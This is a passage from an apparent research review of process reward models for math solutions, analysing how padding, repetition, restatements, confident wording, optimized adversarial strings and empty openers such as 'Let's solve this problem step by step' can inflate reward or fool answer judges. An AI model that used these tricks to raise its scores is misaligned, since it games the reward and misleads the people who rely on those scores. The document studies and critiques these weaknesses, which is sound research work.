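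Liu and colleagues note in their survey that trained models tend either to add many correct but unnecessary steps or to write very few. How the step scores are combined explains much of this difference. Summing positive scores rewards every extra step, while taking the minimum means an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it. In both cases the model can benefit from announcements, because the PRM scores them about as highly as steps that do real work.

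### Repetition

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with two process reward models in separate runs. Both reward models were trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, one as an ordinary classifier and the other to rank steps by their Q-values. In both runs, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the solutions grew longer and more repetitive.

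To measure repetition, they removed the formulas from each solution and listed all sequences of two consecutive words or punctuation marks. The score for these pairs is

repetition = 1 − (number of different sequences / total number of sequences)

The repetition score is 1 minus the fraction of word pairs that are distinct, or the same calculation for sequences of three words, whichever is higher. For example, "so x is five so x is five" contains seven pairs, four of them distinct, so it scores 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. In the failed runs, the score came close to its maximum of 1.

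One of their examples concerns an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. The model correctly worked out that the fifth term is 9, which makes the sum of the first nine terms 9 × 9 = 81. It then wrote "9 · 99", restarted the solution, and repeated the line "Sum of the first 9 terms" several times. The text ended in fragments such as "Let9".

These runs give only weak evidence that the PRMs score repetition highly. Training added up the step rewards, so a repeated line increased the total whenever its score was positive, even if it scored much lower than the original. Zhang, Shan and colleagues also tested their own reward model, which did not lead to repetition. They attribute this to its explicit link between each step and the final answer. But its step rewards are never positive, so repeating a line could not have increased the total anyway.

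Longer texts reuse more word pairs, so part of any rise in the repetition measure may come from length alone. The example shows that the repetition was real, but the measure cannot separate its effect from that of length.

Gao and colleagues tested repetition more directly by editing correct solutions. They repeated an intermediate step in one edit and added nonsense steps at the end in another. Both edits raised the total reward far above the original solution's. The researchers conclude that the PRM cannot recognize meaningless repetition as bad.

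That conclusion goes further than the test supports, again because the test used totals. Suppose a correct solution has five steps that score 0.90 each, for a total of 4.5. Adding twenty copies of one step would raise the total by 2.6 even if the PRM scored each copy at only 0.13, a clear rejection. Testing whether the PRM overrates the repeated step would require that step's own score and a comparison with other text of the same length, since length may also affect the score.

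Cheng and colleagues report a case in which their PRM failed to stop repetition. They combined its scores with a reward for right answers and doubled the weight of those scores. Until training step 360, no solution with a right answer was highly repetitive. Then a few long, repetitive solutions reached the right answer, and the model's accuracy collapsed within five updates. The answer reward also encouraged these solutions, so the PRM was not solely responsible. The researchers say the PRM missed the repetition because its training data contained no such text. PRM800K comes from a model that wrote ordinary solutions, so human labellers would rarely have seen the same line repeated many times.

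### Restatements of the problem

There is less evidence about restatements. PRMBench's redundant steps also include repeated calculations and unnecessary detours, so its rejection rates don't measure restating the problem alone. Song and colleagues publish step scores for one solution that includes a restatement, the trigonometry example in which GPT-4o introduced the wrong formula. The problem asks for the product of four terms. The solution calls the product x, mentions an identity, and then writes the product out again.

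ReasonEval-7B gave this restatement 71.4 out of 100. The next three steps do the algebra correctly but scored lower, at 20.5, 56.0 and 63.5. The announcement that follows, "Ok, now we just need to compute the sines", scored 84.1, the highest of the five. Math-Shepherd-7B did not show this pattern. It gave the restatement 76.7, the algebra steps between 76.9 and 83.7, and the announcement 79.1.

This solution shows how a restatement can outscore correct work even when the model doesn't score mistakes too high. ReasonEval-7B scored the algebra too low, and the restatement scored higher because it added no new claim that could be wrong. This is weak evidence, since it is a single solution that the researchers chose to illustrate errors.

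Perturbation tests would provide better evidence. *EST-PRM*, by Shihab and colleagues, comes closest to isolating restatement. Inserting restatements weakened the link between Math-Shepherd-7B's scores and correctness far more than inserting neutral filler did. But restatements could do this by scoring highly themselves or by changing the scores of later steps, and the result does not separate these effects.

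None of the eight edits in PRM-BiasBench adds a restatement of the problem. The closest, the "more words" edit, barely changed the scores, but it lengthens a step that already contributes to the solution instead of adding one that contributes nothing, as a restatement does.

A more specific test would insert the same restatement at several points in correct and faulty solutions, and record the scores of the restatement and the steps after it. It would also compare the restatement with a neutral sentence of equal length and with the productive step that originally came next. The comparison with the productive step matters most for search, where both are candidates for the next step.

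The training experiments add little evidence about how PRMs score such steps. In Setlur and colleagues' work, the model that learned only to rephrase the question was rewarded according to a solver's measured success rate, so its behavior does not show how a trained PRM would score a restatement.

### Is a high score for a true step a mistake?

A true step deserves a high score if the score measures validity, which is a serious objection to calling any of these steps overrated. A perfect judge of validity would accept redundant steps as often as other correct steps, and Qwen-PRM-7B accepts the two at almost the same rate. Song and colleagues write that redundancy does not affect correctness. They object to it because it wastes computation and makes solutions harder to follow.

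The objection holds for the score itself but not for every use of it. Suppose that in the discount problem a PRM scores the line that restates the question at 0.98 and the equation 0.8p = 40 at 0.97. Both scores are reasonable as measures of validity, and someone looking for errors would correctly pass both steps. The restatement also does no harm when best-of-N ranks solutions by their lowest step score, because adding it to a solution whose weakest step scores 0.60 leaves the result at 0.60.

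The restatement scores 0.01 higher, so a search that can keep only one of the two steps keeps the restatement. The chance of reaching the right answer is then 0.70 instead of 0.95. One such choice may do little harm, because the solver can still write the equation next. But if the PRM scores a restatement slightly higher every time, the search may run out of steps before it reaches an answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues allowed at most 30 steps per solution in their own beam searches.

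Adding up the scores causes more trouble. A solution with only the equation and "so p = 50", each scoring 0.97, earns 1.94. Putting three restatements in front raises the total to 4.88. Each score is still defensible as a measure of validity, but it is a mistake to treat the total as a measure of how much the solution has achieved.

A progress score would be higher for the equation in both cases. Subtracting each step's validity score from the next step's does not produce such a score. If the opening line "Let p be the original price" also scores 0.98, the restatement's change is 0 and the equation's is −0.01. The subtraction works only when the scores estimate the chance of success.

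The objection also does not explain the one-sentence solutions. "Let's solve this problem step by step" may deserve a high validity score as a first step, but not as a complete solution. Validity scores for individual steps don't measure whether the solution is finished, so whoever combines them into a score for the whole solution has to check that separately, for instance by requiring a final answer.

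Another possibility is to make contribution part of the label from the start. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* does this for puzzles such as rearranging stacked blocks, where a program can find the shortest solution and compare each move with it:

| Move | Label |
|---|---|
| Not allowed in the current position | 0 |
| Allowed, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Allowed, but the best way forward returns to an earlier position | 0.5 |
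| Allowed, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

A move that leads in a circle gets 0.5 on this scale even though it breaks no rule, but it would get full marks under a pure validity label. The scale has no obvious place for a restatement because a restatement, unlike a move, doesn't change the position.

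## Do longer steps score higher?

Padding can also appear in a useful step. Two studies added words to steps while keeping their content, with different results. Zheng and colleagues report in *CoLD* that the longer versions consistently scored higher, but Tiwari and colleagues, who built PRM-BiasBench, found almost no change in scores.

Researchers first found length bias in outcome reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted a reward model's scores for 4,000 outputs against their length and found a strong correlation. Later models don't all share this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school-level word problems, one concise and one verbose. Skywork-Qwen-8B chose the correct solution 84.9% of the time when it was concise and 71.0% when it was verbose, so it favored concise solutions. An older DeBERTa model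 favored verbose ones, with rates of 49.5% and 83.7% respectively.

### The causal argument in CoLD

Zheng and colleagues lengthened solutions either by writing every step twice in a row or by having DeepSeek's language model expand each step slightly. They told the model to keep any mistakes and not to add steps. People compared 300 of the expanded texts with the originals and judged that 95.3% kept their meaning. A PRM then scored the original and longer versions. In the published plot, the scores shift upwards for the DeepSeek versions, but the plot doesn't name the PRM or give the average difference between paired steps.

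The researchers explain the shift with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Two of its paths lead from a step to its score:

step → correctness → score

step → length → score

Only the first path should affect the score. Writing "the sale price is 80% of p, so 0.8p = 40" twice doesn't change the step's correctness, so in the graph any change in score comes from length. The graph also has a node for other influences, such as fluency, which Zheng and colleagues consider minor. But rewording a step changes its style and perhaps its clarity along with its length, so a change in score may not come from length alone.

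To isolate the first path, they subtract the score that length alone would produce:

P(correctness as it is, length ℓ) − P(correctness removed, length ℓ)

where P is the PRM's score. Nobody can observe the second term, since no real step keeps its length while losing its meaning, so CoLD approximates it.

### Three corrections

The corrected score is

r* = r·σ(b) − c·σ(b) − αℓ

where r is the PRM's score, ℓ is the step's length in tokens, and b is the output of a second, smaller model called the bias estimator. The function σ squeezes b into the range from 0 to 1, and c and α are constants.

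The last term is the length penalty. The best value of α was 0.0001, which takes 0.01 off the score of a 100-token step. With α at 0.1, the same step would lose 10 points, far more than any PRM score could make up. At that setting, accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem mathematics test, fell to 38.8%.

The half-billion-parameter bias estimator is meant to detect length and wordy style. Its input is a copy of the step scrambled by random noise, which moves each token up to five places in the model's numbered vocabulary. This destroys much of the meaning but leaves the length intact. Training rewards the estimator for a strong correlation between b and ℓ.

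Joint training changes the PRM as well. It minimizes

L = L_CE + λ_r·ρ_r² − λ_b·ρ_b²

where ρ_r is the correlation between the PRM's score and length, and ρ_b is the correlation between the estimator's output and length. The constants λ_r and λ_b set the weight of each term. Minimizing L therefore pushes the PRM away from length and the estimator towards it. The cross-entropy term, L_CE, keeps the product r·σ(b) in line with the correctness labels. Developers who don't want to retrain their PRM can leave it fixed and train only the estimator.

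The formula doesn't always penalize length. Its first two terms combine into σ(b)·(r − c). With c at 1.1, a value that worked well for all the solvers tested, r − c is always negative, so a larger σ(b) lowers the score. But one solver did best with c at 0.7. Suppose a step has an r of 0.9, and lengthening it raises σ(b) from 0.5 to 0.6. With c at 1.1, the combined term falls from −0.10 to −0.12, as intended. With c at 0.7, it rises from 0.10 to 0.12, which rewards the longer version.

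### What the corrections changed

For the main test, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a PRM on PRM800K's human labels. For each problem, the PRM chose among eight ordinary solutions and eight lengthened versions. It rated each solution by its lowest step score and picked the highest-rated one. The table gives the results on MATH500 for solutions by Llama-3-70B.

| Corrections used | Accuracy | Average length of chosen solution |
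|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 555.7 tokens |
| Penalty | 44.8% | 495.1 |
| Estimator | 44.8% | 525.0 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 370.4 |
| Estimator and joint training | 48.2% | 494.9 |
| All three | 49.2% | 313.2 |

The paper's ablation table lists the accuracy for the penalty alone as 43.2%, but the average printed beside it is consistent only with the 44.8% given elsewhere.

The full method solved 22 more problems out of 500 than the uncorrected PRM. Neither the penalty nor the estimator improved accuracy on its own. Adding the penalty to the other two corrections shortened the chosen solutions by more than a third but increased the number of problems solved by only five.

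The drop in length is weak evidence about ordinary use because half of the candidates were artificially lengthened. A lengthened copy normally has the same final answer as its original, so choosing the original instead shortens the selection without affecting accuracy. An average of 555.7 tokens also doesn't prove that the uncorrected PRM preferred long solutions, since picking at random would give an average of 555 if the originals averaged 370 tokens and every copy were twice as long. A better test of a preference for length would be whether the PRM ranked copies above their own originals well over half the time.

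Swapping copies for originals can't explain the accuracy gain, so the corrections must have made the PRM select different solutions. Length may have biased its scores before, but joint training may also have improved its scoring in general. On ProcessBench, where nobody had lengthened the solutions, the retrained PRM had an average F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for another Qwen-based PRM trained on PRM800K. Retraining can't fully explain the gain, though, because the estimator and penalty together reached 48.0% without changing the PRM.

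The gain also varied with the solver. With all three corrections, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 37.0% to only 37.2% for solutions by MetaMath-Mistral-7B, and from 30.4% to 31.4% for those by MuggleMath-13B. It rose from 85.2% to 90.4% for those by the much stronger Qwen3-Next-80B.

### Added words in PRM-BiasBench

Four of the harmless edits in PRM-BiasBench concern length and wording. The table gives the average change in the solution's score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

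| Edit | Qwen-PRM-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |

Every edit lowered the average score slightly, even adding words, which should have raised it if these PRMs rewarded length. This may be because the PRMs score GPT-4o's wording a little lower than the original. Comparing the first two rows removes that shared effect. Longer versions then score 0.01 higher for Skywork-7B and the same for Qwen-PRM-7B.

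Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have largely overcome the length and style biases of outcome reward models. Human reviewers could discard pairs with large score changes, which may have favored this result. But the review is unlikely to have hidden a moderate preference, because a typical rise of 0.10 would have been too small to trigger a review and would have appeared in the average.

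The order of whole steps seems to matter more than the order of statements within one. When Shihab and colleagues rearranged steps that didn't depend on each other, the score rose by more than a tenth of its original value in 32.8% of solutions for Math-Shepherd-7B, 30.2% for Skywork's PRM and 21.5% for Qwen's. But these results aren't directly comparable with PRM-BiasBench's, because they count how often scores rose, while PRM-BiasBench gives an average in which rises and falls cancel out.

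### Why the two studies disagree

Newer PRMs still seem to have a length bias. CoLD's main PRM was trained only on PRM800K, whereas Tiwari and colleagues tested later models from Qwen and Skywork. But CoLD also applied its estimator and penalty to a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from the same family as Qwen-PRM-7B. With Llama-3-70B's solutions, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 45.0% to 49.0%, and the average length fell from 595.2 tokens to 330.6. For the older Math-Shepherd PRM, accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 47.2%, though it should have gained more than the Qwen model if newer PRMs were immune to length.

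Human labels don't obviously explain the bias either. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) reports that PRM800K's labellers marked 90.4% of steps under 50 characters as correct, compared with 92.1% of steps of 200 to 500 characters. A regression that also accounts for a step's type, position and difficulty does link length to correctness, so the labels could still teach a mild preference for longer steps. Only 3% of the steps exceed 200 characters, so a step written twice may be longer than nearly any step in the PRM's training data.

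Long steps can also score lower. Murugaboopathy and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judge the same steps. It accepted 62.2% of those with 200 to 500 characters, about 30 percentage points fewer than the human labellers did. For shorter steps, the gap was 7 to 10 points. Length may not be the cause, because long steps tend to come late in a solution, where GPT-5-mini is harsher anyway.

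Differences between the edits explain only some of the disagreement. PRM-BiasBench contains no duplicated steps, and a PRM might react differently to duplication than to added words. But CoLD's plot shows higher scores for the DeepSeek rewordings, which resemble the GPT-4o edits. Some of the rewordings may have repaired mistakes despite the instructions. If the 4.7% that failed the human check had all turned a wrong step scoring 0.1 into a correct one scoring 0.9, the average score would have risen by nearly 0.04 even without length bias. Zheng and colleagues don't report how the meaning changed in those cases.

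A more important difference is that the CoLD plot shows scores for steps, while Tiwari and colleagues recorded one score per solution, taken from its lowest-scoring or last step. Suppose adding words to one step of a seven-step solution raises that step's score by 0.07. If the edited step is equally likely to be any of the seven, the solution's score rises by at most 0.01 on average, because the edit has no effect unless it changes the step that determines that score. This dilution would be weaker if the edit lengthened every step.

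The studies also differed in how large an effect they counted as noticeable. A change of 0.01 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can determine which of two versions of the same solution is chosen. In CoLD, the penalty lowers a step's score by only another 0.005 when the step grows from 50 to 100 tokens. Yet adding that penalty to the other two corrections cut the average length from 494.9 tokens to 313.2, so many of the choices must have been close. A PRM whose scores barely change when words are added could therefore still choose many lengthened copies.

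Shihab and colleagues later inserted restatements and checks into solutions. The score from Qwen's PRM rose by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions, compared with 11.8% for Skywork's. But the study averaged the step scores, so an inserted step that scores above the average raises it whatever its length. The result therefore doesn't contradict PRM-BiasBench or settle whether longer steps score higher.

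A decisive experiment would give the same steps to the PRMs from both studies. Each step, correct or wrong, would appear in four versions: the original, a rewording of equal length, a rewording twice as long, and the original written twice. Both studies lack the equal-length control, which separates the effect of new wording from that of extra words. People would have to check a random sample of the edits without seeing the scores, and the researchers would have to publish both step and solution scores.

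If only the duplicated steps scored higher, the choice of edit would explain the disagreement. If scores rose only with CoLD's own PRM, that would suggest the disagreement comes from the choice of model. If the longer rewordings got higher step scores than the equal-length ones but not higher solution scores, the bias would be real, and PRM-BiasBench would have missed it by scoring whole solutions.

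## Do words that sound like checking or certainty raise the score?

Text made up mostly of connectives like "therefore" sharply raised the scores that one small PRM gave to flawed solutions, but had little effect on two larger PRMs. There is less evidence about a confident tone, and no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of "let me verify" on a step's score.

Suppose a solver working on the discount problem has wrongly concluded that the shirt originally cost $48. The table lists four ways it might continue.

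| Type of wording | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Real check | "20% off 48 is 9.60, which leaves 38.40, not 40." | It exposes the error |
| Announced check | "Let me verify this result." | Nothing, unless a calculation follows |
| Connective | "Therefore, p = 48." | An appearance of logic |
| Confident tone | "Clearly, the original price is 48." | An appearance of certainty |

The real check deserves a high score by any measure because it is true and will probably make the solver start again. The announced check contains nothing false, so a PRM that scores validity can accept it even though 48 is wrong. The last two examples should score low, and the question is whether "therefore" or "clearly" raises their scores above that of a bare "p = 48".

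### Connectives in optimized text

The evidence about connectives comes from the strings that Tiwari and colleagues optimized to make flawed solutions score well. They tried shorter strings as well as the 100-token ones. The table gives the average scores on the eight solutions not used to build the strings.

| PRM | No added text | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
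| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The largest average gain for Skywork-7B was 0.07. The average covers only eight solutions, so a rise of 0.56 in one solution's score could account for the whole gain.

The two larger PRMs may be less robust than these numbers suggest, because the search may have failed to find effective strings. Even on the solutions used to build the strings, adding them raised Skywork-7B's average score only from 0.287 to 0.352 and lowered Qwen-PRM-7B's from 0.658 to 0.437.

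The text was also added in different places. For the Skywork models, only the last step's score counts, and the text came after the solution, so the PRM produced that score right after processing the text. For Qwen-PRM-7B, the lowest step score counts, and text added after an error could not have raised it, so the text came between the problem and the solution. This means the Qwen experiment doesn't test whether a "therefore" at the end of a wrong step raises that step's score.

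Even for Skywork-1.5B, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of connectives, because the strings also contained formatting and nobody scored them with the connectives removed. The one-token string, which raised the score by 0.03, is closer to normal writing than a hundred-token string, but that token may not have been a connective.

### How much of a learned gain is style?

Tiwari and colleagues' training experiment produced more natural text. Training raised the average score of the solver's answers by 0.395, and rewording those answers removed 0.169 of that gain. The researchers attribute this 43% of the gain to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

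The 43% would be too high if rewording lowers scores in general, and the researchers don't report what it does to the untrained solver's answers. Let d be the amount by which rewording lowers the untrained solver's average. The share of the gain due to learned style is then

(0.169 − d) / 0.395

If d is 0.02, the average drop in Skywork-7B's scores for ordinary solutions, the share is 38%. If rewording instead lowers every score by the same percentage, the untrained average of 0.246 falls by 0.065 and the share is 26%. The share would exceed 43% only if rewording raised the untrained solver's scores.

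The label "content" is also too broad. Rewording changes the words and sentence structure but keeps the steps. If a solver had learned to write "Let me verify this result", rewording might change the line to "We now confirm this result", which is just as empty. Any reward for announcing a check would remain after rewording and count as content, as would any reward for the number or order of steps.

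This may explain how the solver had a content gain of 0.226 while its accuracy on its training problems stayed below 4%. The solver may also have written more correct early steps without reaching the answer, but Tiwari and colleagues did not measure how many steps were correct. The experiment gives good reason to think that wording affected the reward, but it doesn't show which words did or how much of the gain came from superficial features as a whole.

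### Does a confident tone help?

One PRMBench category tests false statements made with great confidence. The open PRMs that Song and colleagues tested averaged 64.2 in it, their best result in any of the eight categories that contain errors. Qwen-PRM-72B scored 78.6 and Qwen-PRM-7B 78.5, compared with 86.1 for humans.

The same PRMs averaged 64.2 on confident errors and 61.5 on ordinary false statements. But the confident category has fewer wrong steps per solution, 1.7 out of 14.2 instead of 2.8 out of 13.8, which raises the score a PRM can get without detecting anything. A PRM that accepted every step would score 46.8 on confident errors and 44.4 on ordinary ones. The averages are above these baselines by almost the same amount, 17.4 and 17.1 points. Qwen-PRM-7B has a clearer lead on confident errors, at 31.7 points above the baseline compared with 27.4 on ordinary ones.

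The first confident error also appears later, at step 11.4 on average, compared with step 8.0 for ordinary false statements. By then the solution contains more correct work for the error to contradict, which may make the error easier to spot.

A confident tone can raise a wrong step's score even when the PRM still rejects the step. Suppose a wrong step scores 0.40 when it begins with "clearly" and 0.15 when it begins with "I think". With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM rejects both versions and gets full credit, even though "clearly" raises the score by 0.25. PRMBench has no hedged versions of its confident errors, so it can't detect this effect.

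*One Bias After Another* did make the matched comparison, but with preference reward models. Developers train these on people's choices between whole responses, not on labels for steps. The researchers wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The questions came from four collections, including a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

An ideal reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a direct wrong answer. All five models preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong answer more often than not. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

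A second test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would favor high confidence mainly on questions it could answer correctly. The preferred label correlated only weakly with whether the model could answer correctly, with correlations from roughly zero to 0.35.

PRMs may not have this bias, because their labels usually concern correctness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the bias in preference models partly to human raters, who tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. A labeller who only has to say whether 0.8p = 40 is correct has less opportunity to do that. But the paper also cites evidence that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive text, which could affect step labels.

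A PRM could learn to reward confident wording even from perfectly accurate labels, if correct steps tend to be worded more confidently. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined the explanations that language models gave when they classified classroom talk. Tentative words such as "might", and phrases such as "I think" and "I realize", were more common in the incorrect explanations. Correct explanations were more often plain assertions.

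If mathematical solutions follow the same pattern, tone helps predict whether a step is correct. Suppose 80% of steps are correct, and "I think" appears in 5% of the correct steps and 20% of the wrong ones. A step with the phrase then has a 50% chance of being correct, and a step without it has an 83% chance. A PRM that had learned only these frequencies would give sensible scores on average, but a solver could raise the score of a wrong step from 0.50 to 0.83 by deleting "I think".

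Testing a PRM for this would be fairly simple because *EST-PRM* already contains solutions with added words like "clearly". The test would only need a hedged version of each step to compare with the confident one.

### Checking phrases and self-correction

*EST-PRM* inserts both restatements and announced checks, such as "let me verify". Its scores are averaged, so they don't show how either kind of step scored on its own.

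Other evidence comes from long solutions in which a model notices a mistake and goes back to fix it. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. Solutions in one set had no errors, while those in the other contained wrong steps that the model later corrected. The table shows how often three PRMs accepted each kind.

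| PRM | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-correcting solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 79% | 27% |

The low values in the second column suggest that the language of self-correction doesn't earn a large bonus. But the comparison doesn't isolate the language, because only the self-correcting solutions contained errors. A PRM that reacted to the errors and ignored every "wait" would also have accepted fewer of these solutions. The phrases could still raise the score, but not enough to make up for the errors.

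Yang and colleagues blame the training data. PRM datasets usually stop at the first error or label every later step as wrong, so they rarely include a correction labelled as correct. In their new data, they labelled a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. In the discount problem, "so two shirts cost 96" would be labelled wrong after p = 48, while the check that leads to 38.40 would be labelled correct.

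A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on this data judged steps in long solutions better than the older PRMs, with an F1 of 82.8 compared with 76.8 for Qwen-PRM-7B. But the labels after the first error may not be the main reason. The researchers also trained a PRM on data that stopped at the first error, adding extra solutions to keep the number of labels the same. With 64 solutions to choose from, both PRMs reached 79.2% on MATH500. On AIME 2024, the PRM trained with labels after the first error reached 23.3% and the other 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

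The same step test better shows how often wrong steps pass in this kind of text. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 97.2% of the correct steps, but 36.6% of the steps it accepted were wrong. Skywork-7B was much stricter, accepting only 35.1% of the correct steps, and 6.4% of the steps it accepted were wrong. These figures cover every kind of step, so they don't show whether checking phrases helped wrong steps pass.

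Counting such phrases in ordinary solutions would not settle the matter either. Yang and colleagues counted words like "rethink" and "reconsider" in their solver's output:

| Problems | Reflection words per solution | Tokens per solution | Reflection words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.5 | 2,339 | 1.1 |
| MATH500 | 5.7 | 5,376 | 1.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 8.3 | 8,150 | 1.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 12,908 | 0.9 |

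Solutions to the hardest problems contain almost five times as many reflection words as solutions to the easiest, but only because they are longer. So comparing the scores of solutions that have many of these words with the scores of those that have few would mostly compare hard problems with easy ones.

Process reward models also have difficulty with the thinking that reasoning models write before their final response. This thinking often contains phrases like "let me revisit", along with abandoned approaches that the response leaves out. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen-PRM-72B to score 1,000 solutions each from DeepSeek-R1 and one of Google's Gemini models. The two models' scores overlapped heavily for thinking but were easier to tell apart for final responses.

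Zou and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs are poorly suited to judging thinking. Overlapping scores are a problem only if one model's thinking was better, and the comparison had no step labels to show that it was. Zou and colleagues also used the PRM to pick 1,000 training examples for a 14-billion-parameter solver. The solver reached 77.0% on MATH500 when the PRM had scored the thinking and 77.8% when it had scored only the responses, a gap of four problems out of 500. Neither result shows whether "let me revisit" raises or lowers a score.

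Reinforcement learning gives a more indirect test, because a solver trained with a PRM should write more checking phrases if the PRM scores them highly. Zhang, Shan and colleagues counted phrases such as "let's check" per 1,000 tokens while training a solver. The rate hardly grew with the two standard PRMs that had led to repetitive text, which is mild evidence that these PRMs don't strongly reward such phrases.

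It is only mild because the solver had an easier way to earn reward, and because the long, repetitive text distorts the rate of checking phrases. If a solution goes from 4 checking phrases in 800 tokens to 12 in 3,000, the count triples, but the rate falls from 5 to 4 per 1,000 tokens.

With the researchers' own reward model, the rate of these phrases rose steadily, and so did accuracy. This reward model estimates the risk h that a step goes wrong and gives the step a reward of log(1 − h). An empty check with a risk of 1% therefore lowers the total reward by about 0.01. A real check can raise it by making a later step safer. For example, cutting that step's risk from 30% to 20% adds 0.13. So the added phrases may belong to useful checks. But the researchers only counted the phrases and didn't check whether a calculation followed, and an improving solver may write more of them for other reasons.

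### Stock openers and answer judges

The most striking results about empty phrases come from answer judges, not PRMs. An answer judge is a language model that receives a problem, the correct answer and a response, and decides whether the response matches the answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such judges responses that contained no answer. The table shows how often three general-purpose models accepted these responses on GSM8K.

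| Entire response | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 90.8% | 53.6% | 6.4% |
| "Thought process:" | 90.9% | 21.1% | 2.6% |
| A colon | 90.8% | 24.4% | 15.0% |
| A blank space | 89.0% | 35.9% | 14.8% |
| A comma | 86.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The wording made little difference to the Qwen model, which accepted a colon as readily as a promise to reason step by step. GPT-4o responded most to the full sentence, so the wording seems to matter for that judge. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a colon or a blank space more often than either phrase.

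The Qwen model's errors depended on whether it could see the problem. When Zhao and colleagues removed the problem and left only the response and the correct answer, the average acceptance rate for ten such responses on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. The model may have been solving the problem itself and crediting the response with its own answer. Asking it to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, raised the rate to 95.5%.

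These rates don't carry over to PRMs. An answer judge that accepts "Let's solve this problem step by step" is clearly wrong, because the sentence contains no answer to compare. A PRM only has to decide whether the sentence is an acceptable step, so Qwen-PRM-7B didn't make this kind of mistake when it gave almost the same sentence a high score.

The experiments on answer judges also covered only openers and symbols. Zhao and colleagues left phrases that suggest reflection or self-verification to future work.

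## Why do fluent but invalid inferences pass?

Qwen-PRM-7B accepts about six in ten PRMBench steps that contradict earlier work or apply a rule where it doesn't hold, and about eight in ten that overlook a condition of the problem. Such steps can read like ordinary mathematics and agree with the lines around them. Tiwari and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers".

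### An error that agrees with its surroundings

The false reversal from the discount problem is an error of this kind. The step "Undo a 20% cut with a 20% rise, so p = 48" uses the problem's numbers, and its arithmetic is right, since 40 × 1.2 is 48. It also resembles a sound rule, because a $10 rise does undo a $10 cut. But the shop took 20% off the original price, while the step adds 20% of the sale price. No earlier line contradicts the step, so a reader has to work out what the 20% refers to in order to find the error.

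*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step logically erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. The false reversal meets both conditions. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) wrote logic problems as facts and rules so that a program could check the second condition. They counted a step as valid if its conclusion could be derived from the facts and the earlier steps. To create an error, they changed one step, confirmed for most error types that a symbolic prover could not derive the changed step, and recalculated every later step from the false result.

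The recalculation keeps the solution consistent after the error. In the discount problem, p = 48 would lead to "so two shirts cost 96", which follows from the wrong price. A PRM that only compares neighbouring lines can therefore catch the mistake only at the step that introduces it.

Chi and Wang tested general-purpose models, not PRMs, on 100 of these solutions, each 7 to 10 steps long. GPT-5 judged 86.6% of the individual steps correctly but found the first invalid step in only 57.5% of the solutions. For Gemini 3.1, the figures were 94.1% and 82.5%. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error is much harder than judging single steps.

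Compounding errors could produce a gap of that size, though. To find an error at step 4, a model has to judge four steps in a row correctly. If its mistakes are independent, a model that judges 86.6% of steps correctly will find the error 56% of the time, and one that judges 94.1% correctly will find it 78% of the time.

### Four edits that break the reasoning

The table gives the average change in a solution's score for PRM-BiasBench's four damaging edits, with the standard deviation in brackets.

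| Edit | Qwen-PRM-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Invented assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Swapped question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Missing question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

In one published example, Jeff works 3 miles away and walks there and back five times a week. The changed-numbers edit makes it 8 miles and seven round trips a week, but the solution still begins with Jeff walking 3 miles. The swapped-question edit puts the same solution after a problem about the lengths of two ropes.

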